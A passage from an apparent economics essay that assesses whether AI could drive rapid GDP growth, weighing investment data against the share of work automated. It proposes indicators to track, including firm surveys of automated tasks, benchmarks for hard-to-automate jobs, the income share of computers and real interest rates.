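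The boom is also small compared with the investment that fast growth would require. In the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its old trend, while other private investment had fallen by 0.7 percent of GDP since 2023–24. Growth of 10 percent a year would require extra investment of more than a quarter of GDP, unless machines became much better value for money.

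An acceleration is still possible. The Federal Reserve analysis was finished before Fable 5.2 came out, and firms need time to reorganise around a new tool. But x can't have been close to 7 percent in the first half of 2026, because most firms had barely started.

### Signs to watch for

GDP would be a late and noisy signal. A rise in x from 1.7 to 2.7 percent adds only 1.4 points to growth, and an ordinary upswing can add as much. Furman estimates that AI construction and the stock market have already raised GDP by 0.6 percent through demand alone. Measured productivity may even fall at first, as it does in Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model.

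The most useful statistic would be x itself, but nobody publishes it regularly. Jones and Tonetti's estimates are decades apart and rely on a chatbot. A yearly survey could ask firms what share of the work people used to do is now done by AI alone, with tasks weighted by pay. A rise in that share of about 3 percentage points a year would point to growth of 5 percent, and a rise of 6 or 7 points a year would point to 10 percent. The survey would have to separate work AI does alone from work it helps with, and subtract new tasks for people.

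Averages could still mislead if all the automation were in offices. So it would help to track the parts of the economy that are slowest to automate, such as construction, nursing and repair work, and to extend tests like the Remote Labor Index to jobs that involve clients, colleagues and physical work. A jump from 2.5 to 41 percent on a test of home repairs would be much better evidence about future growth than the same jump in graphic design.

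The share of national income that goes to computers and software is another good candidate for tracking automation, because statistical agencies already collect most of the data. The share for computers has fallen since about 2000. If it rose for several years while computing kept getting cheaper, AI would be taking on new tasks faster than already automated tasks were losing value.

Investors could react before any of this shows up in the statistics. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, interpret the surge in AI spending as a sign that firms expect a boom. Real (inflation-adjusted) long-term interest rates are a broader test, since they tend to rise when people expect fast growth. With the preferences that Korinek and Suh assume, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by two points. If people generally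 expected 10 percent growth, rates would therefore rise by about 16 points, which would be easy to notice. Smaller rises are harder to interpret, because government borrowing or a construction boom can also cause them, and investors could be wrong.
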